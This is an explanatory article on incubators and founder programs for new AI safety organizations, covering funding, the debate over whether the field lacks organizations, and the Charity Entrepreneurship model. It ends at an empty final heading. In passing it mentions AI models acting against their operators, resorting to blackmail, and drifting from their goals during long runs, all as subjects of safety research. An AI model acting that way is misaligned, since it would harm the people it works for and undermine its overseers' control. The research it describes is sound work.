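# Incubators and founder programs for new AI safety organizations

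## What founder programs are and how they reached AI safety

Founder programs for AI safety help people start new organizations in the field. AI safety aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse, and includes technical research on how the systems behave and work on the laws and institutions that govern them. Most people enter the field by taking a job at an existing organization, and founder programs are for those who would rather start their own. The programs offer some mix of co-founders, advice, office space and money, and they took their methods largely from charity incubators and startup investors.

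Ronak Mehta, for example, has a doctorate in machine learning and spent the summer and autumn of 2024 at MATS, a research program that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors. Mehta then joined the first program of Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator. When Catalyze Impact introduced the program's eleven organizations, Mehta was the sole founder of one, Lyra Research, and was looking for $100,000 to build software agents that would carry out safety research. Another participant, Jacques Thibodeau, was working alone on a very similar idea. The two merged their projects as Coordinal Research and lived on savings while they applied for grants. Their first grant was $10,000. An investor put in $125,000 the same year, and they registered a company in Delaware, although they had originally planned a nonprofit. Coordinal wound down in the spring of 2026.

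### Four kinds of founder program

Programs choose their own labels, which are not very reliable. It is more useful to ask whether a participant arrives with an idea, with a team and with money.

| Kind of program | An idea? | A team? | Money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator | Sometimes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Accelerator | Yes | Yes | Often a little |
| Founder residency | Yes, already tested | Usually | Usually |
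| Funder-led founder search | Sometimes; the funder may propose one | Not necessarily | No; the funder supplies it |

An incubator takes people before they have an organization and helps them start one. For its pilot, announced in *AI safety incubation program applications open*, Catalyze Impact required applicants to either have a preliminary plan for a research organization or be willing to work on someone else's. Participants were to spend the first weeks on joint projects to find out whom they worked well with. Catalyze modelled itself on Charity Entrepreneurship, whose researchers also supply the ideas by working out which charities are worth founding before participants arrive.

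An accelerator is a fixed-length program that tries to speed up the growth of a young team that already exists, usually in return for equity (shares in the company). For its second batch in San Francisco, for example, Seldon Labs sought five to ten teams working on AI security, assurance (checking that a system does what its maker promises) or related infrastructure.

A founder residency offers desks, contacts and advice for several months, with little or no teaching. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, hosts three to six teams for six months. It takes no shares and gives no money of its own. It expects most teams to have funding already, and it turns away applicants who have not yet decided what to build.

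In a funder-led founder search, the funder decides what it would like to see exist, then looks for a person to lead it and offers them a grant. This practice is known as active grantmaking. The largest current example is *Project Tailwind*, run by Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It looks for founders through talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, direct outreach and an open call.

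Programs do not always fit one row of the table. Entrepreneur First, a London investor, runs something close to an incubator for companies. Its co-founder explained in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) that the firm starts with individuals, pays their living costs for twelve weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas, and only then decides whether to invest. Constellation earlier ran a four-month Constellation Incubator that accepted both people without an idea and existing teams. Some founders also go through more than one program. TamperSec, a hardware security company, had support from both Entrepreneur First and Catalyze. Luthien went through Catalyze's pilot as a nonprofit and later presented at Seldon Lab's April 2026 demo day, where startups pitch to investors. Because two or three programs may each list the same organization, adding up their results can count it more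 than once.

Research fellowships and incubators both gather a cohort for some months and often pay a stipend, but their participants do different work. A fellow researches a question under a mentor and leaves with results and references that hiring teams look for. Over 80% of the first cohort of Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* now work full-time in AI safety roles. An incubator participant spends that time choosing a problem, testing a partnership and preparing to raise money, and may leave with an organization or with nothing an employer would recognize.

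Kairos and Constellation, which both run programs for people entering the field, think fellowships steer too many people into research. They argue that ambitious junior people become full-time researchers because that path has clear steps and credentials, even when their skills are better suited to managing or founding. They had an interest in making this argument because they were advertising a residency for generalists, but they also drew on two years of running such programs.

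### What the organizations do and who pays for them

AI safety organizations do several different jobs. Research groups study how to keep AI systems under human control. Redwood Research, for example, helped develop AI control, a set of oversight methods meant to work even if the model is acting against its operators. Luthien's founder set out to turn that research into tools that companies could deploy. Wiser Human, which two participants founded at Catalyze in January 2025, has tested safeguards that steer AI systems away from strategies such as blackmail, according to its *Expression of Interest*.

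Evaluation groups measure what models can do and how they behave. Anchor Research, also from the Catalyze pilot, planned to study AI agents left running for days or weeks, reasoning that a system could pass every short test and still drift away from its goals later. Security organizations protect the models and the machines they run on. TamperSec is building a box for AI hardware in existing servers. The box erases a secret key when someone tampers with it, which could give governments more confidence in chips that help verify an international agreement.

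Policy organizations propose rules, advise officials and supply facts for policy debates. Training organizations such as MATS and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, prepare people to work in all of these areas. Some founders interpret AI safety very broadly. Netholabs, another member of Catalyze's first cohort, records brain activity in mice as a step towards emulating whole brains, and considers this a way to preserve human agency.

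Much of this work has no obvious buyer, so philanthropy pays for a large part of it. Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder. In its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, the head of its AI safety grantmaking put its funding for technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. Most of that money does not go to beginners. Redwood alone is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

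Smaller funders matter more at the very start. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview, lists a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It also lists Manifund, an online platform with public applications and grants, where "regrantors", people given a budget to grant at their own discretion, can approve a grant within days. Four people gave $143,000 this way in August 2023 to start the research group Timaeus, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new research organization to which Coefficient Giving gave $160 million. This is an extreme case that Manifund uses to advertise regranting, but it shows how much larger a later grant can be than the first.

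More money may be coming. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, though they have not committed to doing so. Coefficient Giving was more cautious in its own September announcement, saying it was unclear how much new money would appear and when.

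### Nonprofits, companies and first money

A founder has to decide fairly early whether to build a nonprofit or a company. A nonprofit has no owners, so it keeps any surplus, and donors get back only the work they paid for. Donors usually want to see a theory of change, a statement of the steps by which the organization's work will lead to the effect it wants in the world. They may also ask about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with their grant and what would have happened without it. A company has shareholders, who buy part of it and hope their share will grow in value, and it eventually needs customers.

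Catalyze Impact set up separate groups for donors and investors because they want different things. Its *AI safety seed funding network* invited donors who could give at least $15,000 a year to nonprofits and investors who could put at least $20,000 a year into companies.

Pre-seed funding is the first money to test an idea, and seed funding is the next, larger sum, which pays for building the organization. People use both terms loosely, for grants as well as investments. Requests from Catalyze's first cohort show the amounts involved. Anchor Research could use between $50,000 and $200,000. More Light, a nonprofit that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, wanted around $700,000 for its first year, and TamperSec could use up to $1.5 million for engineering.

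Investors in very young companies often put off valuing the company by using a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), under which they pay now and receive shares at a later funding round. In 2024, Entrepreneur First offered $125,000 for 8% of a company, which implies a valuation of about $1.56 million, and another $125,000 through a SAFE.

A new nonprofit project that has no legal entity yet can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers grants for it. Anchor Research listed a fiscal sponsor in the United States when Catalyze introduced it.

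The public benefit corporation falls between the two forms. It is a US for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. Thibodeau's original venture at Catalyze took this form in the belief that a company could grow faster, and TamperSec expected to convert to it. Most of the cohort were nonprofits or leaned that way, but several were still undecided when they sought funding. Constellation also accepts both nonprofits and for-profits, and describes most of its residents as nonprofits. Coefficient Giving specifically wants what it calls "philanthropic founders", who will provide things that markets would not.

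### From charity incubation to AI safety

The programs appeared in roughly this order:

- 2018–19: Charity Entrepreneurship starts up in 2018 and runs its first formal incubation program in 2019, the date given in Charity Entrepreneurship's *How Did It All Start?* (2021).
- April 2020 to May 2021: the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project tests ways to start organizations concerned with humanity's long-term future.
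- April to December 2023: a team at the research organization Rethink Priorities develops AI risk projects and looks for founders to run them.
- 2023: Catalyze Impact announces an incubator for AI safety research organizations, with a start planned for the second quarter of 2024.
- September 2024: Entrepreneur First opens its def/acc cohort in London; def/acc, or defensive acceleration, means speeding up technology that protects against threats.
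- November 2024 to January 2025: Catalyze runs its pilot, first online and then in London.
- 2025: Seldon Lab runs its first accelerator batch.
- 2025: BlueDot Impact holds its first Incubator Week.
- September 2026: Coefficient Giving launches Project Tailwind.
- January 2027: Constellation's Founders Residency is due to begin on 11 January and end on 2 July.

Moving from charities to AI was a fairly small step for the people involved. Charity Entrepreneurship's launch post listed the "far future" as a possible subject for its second year, after a first year on animals. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, funded by what was then Open Philanthropy, later tried several ways of supporting founders in that area, including those working on AI risk.

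Neither it nor the Rethink Priorities team lasted as an incubator. The first closed mainly because its staff left for other things. Snodin, who led the Rethink Priorities team, explained in *Incubating AI x-risk projects* in December 2023 that it turned away from incubation partly because funders were harder to persuade than it had expected. Snodin also guessed that funding for such work would improve within one to two years. That was about right, judging by Coefficient Giving, whose spending on AI safety doubled in 2025 and was on course to nearly triple in 2026.

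Organizers' reasons for running these programs have changed along with the funding. Catalyze started from the view that AI safety had too few organizations. Three years later, Coefficient Giving, with far more to spend, says the main shortage is of talented people, and that it most needs to find founders.

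## Does AI safety lack organizations?

Whether founder programs are worth running depends largely on whether AI safety needs more organizations. The argument that it does has four premises:

- More people want jobs in AI safety than existing organizations can take on.
- Those organizations cannot grow fast enough to absorb them, or should not.
- Some important work has no organization doing it.
- Some capable people would start an organization with help, but not without it.

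If AI safety has more job-seekers than jobs, almost any competent new employer would be justified. If the reason for starting organizations is that some work is neglected, they need to take on that work, and a new team inside an existing organization might do it just as well. In either case, an incubator is justified only if some founders need one.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started the research organization Apollo Research, made the fullest early case for more organizations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, made a related argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Both disclosed that they had an interest in the conclusion. Kidd called his post hot takes with less support than he would like. He has also advised Catalyze Impact, whose incubator depends on the same argument.

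### More applicants than jobs

Hobbhahn based his argument mainly on hiring. He estimated that Apollo's applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organizations. Other employers and training programs were turning away people he thought someone should clearly hire. He put the number of suitable people at roughly 2 to 20 times the number of places. The low figure is for people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the high figure is for those who could do so within six months with decent mentorship. He had no solid method for this estimate and hoped someone would do it properly.

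Many of these people could try independent research on a grant, but Hobbhahn saw that as a stopgap. People with families or established careers rarely accept the risk, and many work better in a team. Catalyze likewise argued in its pilot proposal that independent research is a poor option for anyone with a mortgage. A machine learning engineer who had led a team replied to Hobbhahn's post after spending a year and a half on independent research while many safety organizations turned down their applications. The engineer wanted to start an organization but later added that the post had led to a good position, so in this case an introduction to an employer was enough.

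Kidd's 2025 figures come from MATS, where applications from would-be mentors were growing 50% a year and applications from would-be participants were growing even faster, while the number of researchers deployed grew only 25% a year. Kidd would like the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growth of 25% a year would make it about six times larger in that time. A tenfold increase would require about 33% a year, and a hundredfold increase about 78%. If MATS is at all typical, the field's current growth rate is therefore not very far below what the lower target requires.

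Rejections can overstate how many capable people the field turns away, because six employers may each report refusing the same person. Low acceptance rates can also result from a job's popularity. Kidd put the hiring rate for operations roles at MATS at about 2%, even though many such roles, such as those in finance or human resources, need no specialist knowledge of AI safety. MATS accepted 33% of applicants to its research program in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, but these rates don't directly measure how many of the rejected applicants could have done useful work.

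Some people think the surplus hardly matters because a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value, and those few find jobs anyway. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably identify these researchers in advance, that they achieve more with a team around them, and that there is no particular reason to stop growing the field at its current size. These are reasonable answers, but they do not show that the next few hundred people would be worth the time it takes to train them.

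The shortage of jobs has probably become less severe for people who get into the best programs. In 2023, Hobbhahn hoped that at least half of MATS participants would find jobs immediately afterwards, but thought the field was not close to that. A high share of Astra fellows are now in full-time safety roles, though this is a looser measure and comes from a different program.

### Why existing organizations do not simply grow

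Expanding an existing organization is usually cheaper than starting a new one, because it already has managers, an office and a reputation. Hobbhahn agreed that people should normally join an existing organization and help it grow, but his case for founding new ones depended on speed.

Hobbhahn compared solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which employed about 130,000 and 400,000 people. At the time, between 100 and 500 people worked on alignment full-time, so a comparable effort would have to be about a thousand times larger. If transformative AI arrived around 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected it by 2033 or sooner and wanted much of the growth to come early, so the field would have to grow tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of existing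 organizations could manage tenfold growth in four years but probably not in two.

The comparison is loose, because much of the Manhattan Project's workforce built and ran factories, and nobody has shown that alignment research divides into a hundred thousand jobs. Shorter timelines also weaken the case for founding somewhat, because a new team spends its first months raising money, hiring and registering. Even so, Coefficient Giving put more effort into finding founders as its timelines shortened, because critical gaps remained and it had not received good applications to fill them.

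Organizations also stay small for other reasons. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had favored expanding existing organizations until people working at them explained that larger teams are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and that a mistake in one project can damage the reputation of the others. Catalyze heard much the same and did not expect this to change soon.

A field with many separate teams can also try more approaches. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, proposed pursuing research plans that would not all fail for the same reason. Kidd also thought many new funders were looking for knowledgeable people to lead organizations, and might choose worse leaders if the field did not supply good ones. But separate teams can each make serious mistakes. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post preferred sub-organizations fully controlled by established organizations.

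Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, made a sharper objection in reply to Kidd. Habryka argued that anyone who only wants the field to be bigger should work at a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb many people, and help it recruit more. Habryka thinks growth at many of these organizations does harm, so this was not career advice. Habryka wants more organizations to be founded, but by people who have worked out their own understanding of the problem, and not for the sake of headcount.

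Kidd answered that a great founder would expand safety research at least as much by starting a research organization or training program as by working at a large company. That may be true, but Kidd gave no evidence about ordinary founders. Habryka seems right on headcount alone, because the leading AI companies were doubling or tripling in size each year by Kidd's figure, and a new nonprofit with five employees adds little to that. Such a nonprofit can still do work that a large company cannot do credibly, such as evaluating that company's models from outside.

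Funding has made expansion easier since 2023, at least for the strongest organizations. Redwood Research had tried to grow fairly quickly but was shrinking again when Hobbhahn wrote. It now has a large grant from Coefficient Giving, which says it pays special attention to expanding its best grantees when it renews their grants.

### Work that nobody has taken on

Coefficient Giving made the strongest version of this claim when it advertised for recruiters to help it find founders. Of all the activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI, it said, perhaps most have no significant project behind them. The main reason it gave was that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of them. Its examples included:

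- policy work in important countries that the field has neglected
- software to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work
- ways for rival companies or countries to de-escalate a crisis
- better systems for reporting and tracking AI incidents
- technology to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty

Others describe a similar gap. In a job advertisement, *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), the AI governance research organization GovAI states that there is more important work than there are organizations to do it. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, wrote more cautiously that the field seems "at least partly bottlenecked" by a lack of organizations. They built a public page of incubators, fiscal sponsors and investors after Kidd kept sending the same links to potential founders.

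Skeptics reply that organizations are scarce only because there are too few good ideas and too few senior researchers who can turn them into a program of work. Hobbhahn thought people could learn to lead research by doing it, and he knew many people without experience leading research who could run a program for three to ten researchers. A new group might spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work and develop its own ideas later. He also expected new organizations to create mentors, because many capable mentors worked full-time at large AI companies and taught few newcomers there.

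Kidd pointed to several research areas that could already use more people, including AI control and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer). He added that if ideas really are scarce, funders should make many speculative bets, hold contests and support incubators for research ideas.

This defense contains some tension, because a group that starts by repeating existing work creates jobs but does not fill a gap, and it may draw still more people into areas that already have plenty. But much of Coefficient Giving's list does not depend on a brilliant research idea. An incident-reporting system, for example, needs someone who can win companies' cooperation and run a service. The skeptics' objection therefore applies mostly to new research groups.

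A list of gaps also reflects its author's judgment. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* (2025) is a useful public example that gives reasons for each project and suggestions for the first few months. But a gap may exist because someone tried to fill it and failed, or because the work is less valuable than it sounds. Funders may also disagree with the list, as the Rethink Priorities team found.

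The number of promising applications also depends on whether the funder is inviting them. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who ran technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), held off on an open call because nobody had time to read the proposals. By May 2026 Coefficient Giving had closed one of its calls so that staff could focus on finding founders. Some people with good ideas may have had nowhere suitable to send them.

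### Founders who would not start alone

Hobbhahn thought many people were "lurking", willing to join a new organization quickly but not to be the first to commit. Kidd blamed temperament and status. He argued that the people most worried about catastrophic AI risk tend to be skeptical and risk-averse, which makes them poorly suited to founding an organization. He also argued that the field gives researchers more prestige and often better pay than founders, so talented people have little reason to leave research. Kidd offered examples but no measurements.

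Kidd's own experience counts against the usual reply that great founders succeed without help. At a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure ran in the winter of 2021–22, he met people and made impressions that helped MATS grow, and he thinks this would probably have been hard otherwise. Founders outside the main offices in Berkeley and London may never meet the people who decide on grants. Kidd's first answer, that the Silicon Valley accelerator Y Combinator has produced some great startups, is less convincing because a program can pick founders who would have done well anyway.

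Ronak Mehta, a participant in Catalyze's program, could not imagine Coordinal Research existing without it. On average, participants estimated that the program had brought their work as founders forward by about eleven months, which suggests that many would eventually have become founders anyway. Both the testimonial and the estimates come from people who had just finished the program, and Catalyze chose which testimonials to publish. If the average is roughly right, incubators mostly save time, which matters more to someone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

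People are willing to try founding AI safety organizations. Catalyze received about 130 expressions of interest before it opened applications for its pilot. More recently, *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) described recruiting for a two-week program for co-founders in San Francisco. The first two days brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. After several days of searching, the organizers had 30 participants and were turning away people they considered strong. Active recruiting can therefore find would-be founders at short notice, though it was not yet known whether these participants would go on to build anything.

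For some people the obstacle is income. Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person, enough for a group of up to five to do research for about a year. GovAI's offer, dated July 2026, is fairly close to this. It gives a person who wants to start an organization one year's salary, with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders.

Hobbhahn thought the field would lose very little from such bets even if more than half of the new organizations failed, since many of the people involved would otherwise have no job in AI safety. This reasoning fits rejected applicants better than the founders that programs most want, who usually have other good options. In its pilot proposal, Catalyze listed a medium-likelihood risk that the program would take up the time of talented people who could have spent it better elsewhere.

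### From a shortage of money to a shortage of grantmakers

In 2023 most discussion was about money. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the field, had collapsed the previous November. Hobbhahn thought AI safety was underfunded, and said that funders were waiting for good proposals while potential founders were waiting for signs that funding was available.

Two funders who replied to Hobbhahn described different constraints. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, named money and strategic direction as its main constraints. Even if donations doubled, the manager expected to support more independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organizations. Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, wanted to spend more on AI safety but was the only person there working mainly on technical grants. Cotra also set a higher bar for funding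 someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or career change, because new organizations with inexperienced founders often brought complications.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's Peter Favaloro still thought that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical safety funding. But he reported that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start. More grantmakers would not have solved that problem unless they also helped create projects.

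The prospect of much more money then changed the discussion. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, predicted in its *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon become available for safety work. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide made AI safety grants, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. An annual total of $1 billion would be about $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker.

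Coefficient Giving, where Hazell works, made the argument in full when it was hiring in May 2026. It expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It said that if it hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. It routinely filled fewer positions than planned. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money could take years to reach projects. This support is not fully independent, because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, as the guide discloses.

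One critic, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five established organizations that could use an extra $10 million and asked why Coefficient Giving did not fund them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two. Coefficient Giving replied that some organizations want other funders, some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and some are waiting for staff to assess them. Only the last of these reasons clearly reflects a shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's better argument was that planning a new project and finding someone to lead it takes far longer than judging an application.

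Hiring may not be enough, because when a few people investigate every grant, the work grows with the amount of money. Lightcone Commons, a new platform from Lightcone Infrastructure, tries to spread the work by letting several funders rely on the same evaluators and split the cost of a project.

A new organization therefore uses some of the field's scarcest time before it has done any work. A founder program that produces many similar early proposals could lengthen the queue, or shorten it if funders trusted the program's selection enough to do less checking themselves.

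Some AI safety work is still short of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argued in November that groups organizing public support for slowing AI down have been very underfunded and need money within weeks. Gates used to run such a group, and most of the groups wrote their own descriptions for the post, but it is a reminder that one kind of work can receive little money even when total funding is large.

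The new money may not last, either. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), written for a strategy summit in October, is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter would have guessed more than 10%. Chen suspects that several of the largest safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could hurt many new organizations just when they need a second grant. Another commenter wondered whether this would matter much, since money for AI safety might be worth less if AI progress had stalled.

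### How to check for a shortage

A count of organizations will not settle whether AI safety has too few, because even an accurate count would not show how many there ought to be. Counts can also be inaccurate. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* listed 25 people at one research center, but an employee there pointed out that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The analysis also included Google DeepMind but left out the safety teams at other leading AI companies. The following signs are more informative, especially together.

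| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled jobs | People with the right skills are scarce, and a new organization would compete for them | Low pay, an unpopular location or an unrealistic standard | Anyone can see vacancies; employers know which searches failed |
| Rejected applicants | There are too few places, if the people rejected are good enough | The same people apply everywhere, or the employer is simply popular | Some programs publish acceptance rates; only they can judge quality |
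| Unowned problems | Somebody should take on the work, in a new or an existing organization | Earlier attempts failed, or the work is confidential or not worth doing | Anyone can read the lists, but must check each gap |
| Unspent grant money | Funders lack good projects or the staff to assess them | Donors are saving on purpose, or the money has not yet arrived | Mostly the funders |

If good applicants go without jobs while employers have few vacancies, the field needs more places to work, and new organizations are one way to provide them. If those employers also have posts they cannot fill, the field probably lacks particular skills, and a new organization could make that shortage worse. If money goes unspent while problems have no one working on them, that suggests a shortage of founders or grantmakers. Telling which requires knowing how many proposals meet a funder's standard but are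 still waiting to be read. Funders could publish that number, but outsiders generally cannot see it.

Public evidence in late 2026 fits a shortage of people to lead or fund specific projects better than a general shortage of employers. It does not prove that any particular organization should exist. To judge that, someone considering a proposal can ask which existing organizations have declined the work and why, whether a funder would support it, and what the founders would do if no one funded it.

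## The Charity Entrepreneurship model

Charity Entrepreneurship's researchers recommend a few ideas for new charities, and the program then recruits would-be founders, pairs them up and helps each pair start one. The London-based organization renamed itself Ambitious Impact in February 2024 and kept Charity Entrepreneurship as the name of its incubation program. The organization works mainly on global health, poverty and farmed animals. AI safety incubators have borrowed from its method, Catalyze most directly, so it matters how much the method depends on those subjects.

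### From a list of ideas to a funded charity

Each round begins with research. In the year to March 2025, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Trustees' Annual Report* (2025), staff cut a list of about 130 ideas for helping farmed animals to three, and two lists of about 240 ideas on health and poverty to four each. Meanwhile, a recruitment team went through thousands of applications to find 10 to 20 participants for each program. Applicants do not need an idea of their own, but staff will assess one if they bring it.

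Training lasts about eight weeks and is mostly online, with two weeks in London. Participants learn to estimate cost-effectiveness, plan, manage people and raise money. They also do small projects together, and by the end most have chosen a co-founder and one of the recommended ideas. The program covers their costs. For the round that begins in February 2027, Ambitious Impact offers stipends starting at $5,000 a month.

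Each pair then writes a proposal with a budget. Staff comment on it and send it to the Seed Network, a group of about thirty individual donors. Charity Entrepreneurship tells applicants that about 95% of projects receive seed funding, currently $150,000 to $190,000. Most of the selection happens earlier, first among the ideas and then among the applicants.

After launch, the charities can use one of two fiscal sponsors and keep their access to mentors and donors. For years the weak point was funding after the seed grant ran out. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* estimates that an average charity needs $150,000 for its first year and about $2 million for the next four. Charity Entrepreneurship thought the same donors funded both stages but found the seed grants much easier to cover because they were smaller. Most large institutions saw charities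 at the later stage as still too young and too small. In March 2025 Ambitious Impact secured $500,000 a year for three years to help fill this gap. That is roughly what one charity needs each year at this stage, according to the estimate above, so the charities still depend mostly on other donors.

### How lead paint became a charity

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) is one of the program's successes, so it is not typical, but it is unusually well documented. It came out of the health and development policy part of the 2020 research round. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2019/2020* allots nearly 4,000 hours to that round across four causes, with about 80% of the time going to the longest reports.

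| Stage | Time per idea | Ideas examined | Ideas kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sort | 20 minutes | 256 | 31 |
| Short report | 2 hours | 31 | 7 |
| Full report | 80 hours | 7 | 2 |

In the quick sort, researchers spent about five minutes on each of four methods. They roughly estimated cost-effectiveness, asked what experts thought, and scored each idea on a weighted factor model, using criteria and weights fixed in advance. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted factor model* gives the main criteria as the strength of the idea, how hard it would be to carry out, what might limit it, and its side effects. The fourth method, "informed consideration", had no fixed criteria and allowed softer evidence.

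Researchers relied on informed consideration alone for the two-hour reports on policy. Charity Entrepreneurship thought policy was too complex and varied for rigid scoring, and expected experts to disagree about it more than usual.

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Top Health and Development Policy Charity Ideas We're Researching in 2020* (2020) ranked lead paint regulation first among 31 ideas. Lead damages children's brains and lowers their later earnings, only 36% of countries regulated it in paint, and hardly anyone opposed such laws. The researchers dropped salt iodization because many organizations already worked on it, and voter information campaigns because a combined analysis of seven randomized trials had found no effect. They also dropped the idea of helping governments choose cost-effective programs, because another organization was already doing this and they thought it would be better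 to support it than to start a rival.

The full report added a cost-effectiveness model. Its main unit was the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and the researchers converted gains in income into the same unit. Charity Entrepreneurship's *2020 Top Charity Ideas* (2020) estimated that a lead paint charity could avert the equivalent of one DALY for $156. The estimate for a charity campaigning for higher alcohol taxes was lower, at $96, but that charity would face a powerful industry and probably struggle to raise money. The researchers recommended both but were more cautious about alcohol, so the model was not the only basis for their decision.

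IPEN, an international network that had helped pass lead paint laws in over 20 countries, told the researchers that groups in the field were mainly short of money. It suggested that funding those groups might do more good than starting a new one. The researchers still saw room for a new organization in some African countries where IPEN had no partner.

Jack Rafferty and Lucia Coulter took up the idea. They announced the charity in October 2020 with a seed grant of $60,000, enough for most of a year, as Jack and LuciaC (2020), in *Introducing LEEP*, explained. They planned to spend two months testing paint in Malawi and meeting officials there, and put the chance that Malawi would be their first campaign at about 60%. It was, and their first policy change came after eight months, according to Zarosa (2023), in *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?*

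LEEP's *2025 paint program metrics by country* (2026) lists 42 programs. Seven have regulation in place. In three, repeat studies have found that lead paint's market share fell by more than half, and none has yet recorded a fall of more than 80%.

In its original model, Charity Entrepreneurship assumed that paint caused 25% of people's exposure to lead, and called this conservative. Rethink Priorities later estimated in *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries* that paint accounts for about 7.5% of lead's economic cost, with a plausible range of 2% to 15%, but warned that the data were very thin. Exposure and economic cost are not quite the same, but if 7.5% were the right share and nothing else in the model changed, the cost per DALY would rise from $156 to about $520. LEEP's own later estimate was $14. Models like these can help to rank ideas, but their estimates for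 any one idea can be several times too high or too low.

### The record and who estimated it

Charity Entrepreneurship launched over 50 charities between 2018 and August 2025. By then, those charities had raised more than $68 million, and Charity Entrepreneurship had paid out $3.6 million in seed grants. According to Ambitious Impact's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025), the next four charities shared $696,000, an average of $174,000 each and nearly three times what LEEP received. Ambitious Impact launched nine charities in the year to March 2025 and aims to reach about 20 a year. It says its main constraint is now a shortage of excellent founders.

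The best-known estimate of how many Charity Entrepreneurship charities succeed comes from March 2023, when there were 23 of them. Zarosa reported that 40% matched or exceeded the most cost-effective charities in their fields. Another 40% were in a "steady state", doing less good or doing it with less certainty. The remaining 20% had closed or might close. Charity Entrepreneurship made these estimates itself and published them in a post that also advertised its next program. It puts every new charity in the middle group for the first year.

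Several readers thought 40% was implausibly high for such young, small charities. One asked whether the measurement was circular, because an organization that picks ideas it believes are cost-effective and then judges the results using the same research will usually find that it chose well. Joey Savoie, the co-founder who then ran the organization, agreed that this was a concern and said the remedy was outside evaluation. The reader replied that outside evaluators might rely on the same studies and repeat the same mistakes. Savoie defended the success rate by arguing that charities face less competition than startups and can succeed at a smaller scale. A charity that spends $1 million a year and is twice as effective as the best alternatives would count as a success, whereas a startup investor would barely notice a company of that size.

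Some evidence comes from outside evaluators. GiveWell, which seeks the most cost-effective charities in global health, had funded nine of the charities by 2025, almost a fifth of the total. GiveWell does not fund animal welfare, so the share is higher among the charities it would consider. A grant does not mean that GiveWell ranks a charity among its very best. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that a family planning charity from the program could be 26 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, slightly above the charity's own figure of 22. Animal Charity Evaluators has recommended two of the animal charities.

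These judgments all concern individual charities, and evaluators tend to look at the promising ones. Nobody outside the organization seems to have published an assessment of the whole portfolio. The charities wrote their own updates for Ambitious Impact's June 2025 impact review, and the auditor's opinion on Ambitious Impact's accounts does not cover its claims about impact.

Charity Entrepreneurship's figures for the number of people reached deserve the least weight. The August 2025 announcement gives both "more than 75 million" and "more than 35 million", and the trustees' figure for the same year is 47 million. One commenter on Zarosa's post, who runs a health charity, said that $10,000 would be enough to reach a million people in Uganda with a message of any kind.

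Some charities close. One founder, who now helps run the program, shut down a nonprofit in West Africa because it was not delivering results, and talked about the decision on the podcast Lead with Heart. The program has a good record of starting charities that survive, raise money and sometimes impress demanding evaluators, but it is still unknown whether 40% of them really match the best in their fields.

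### Founding to Give

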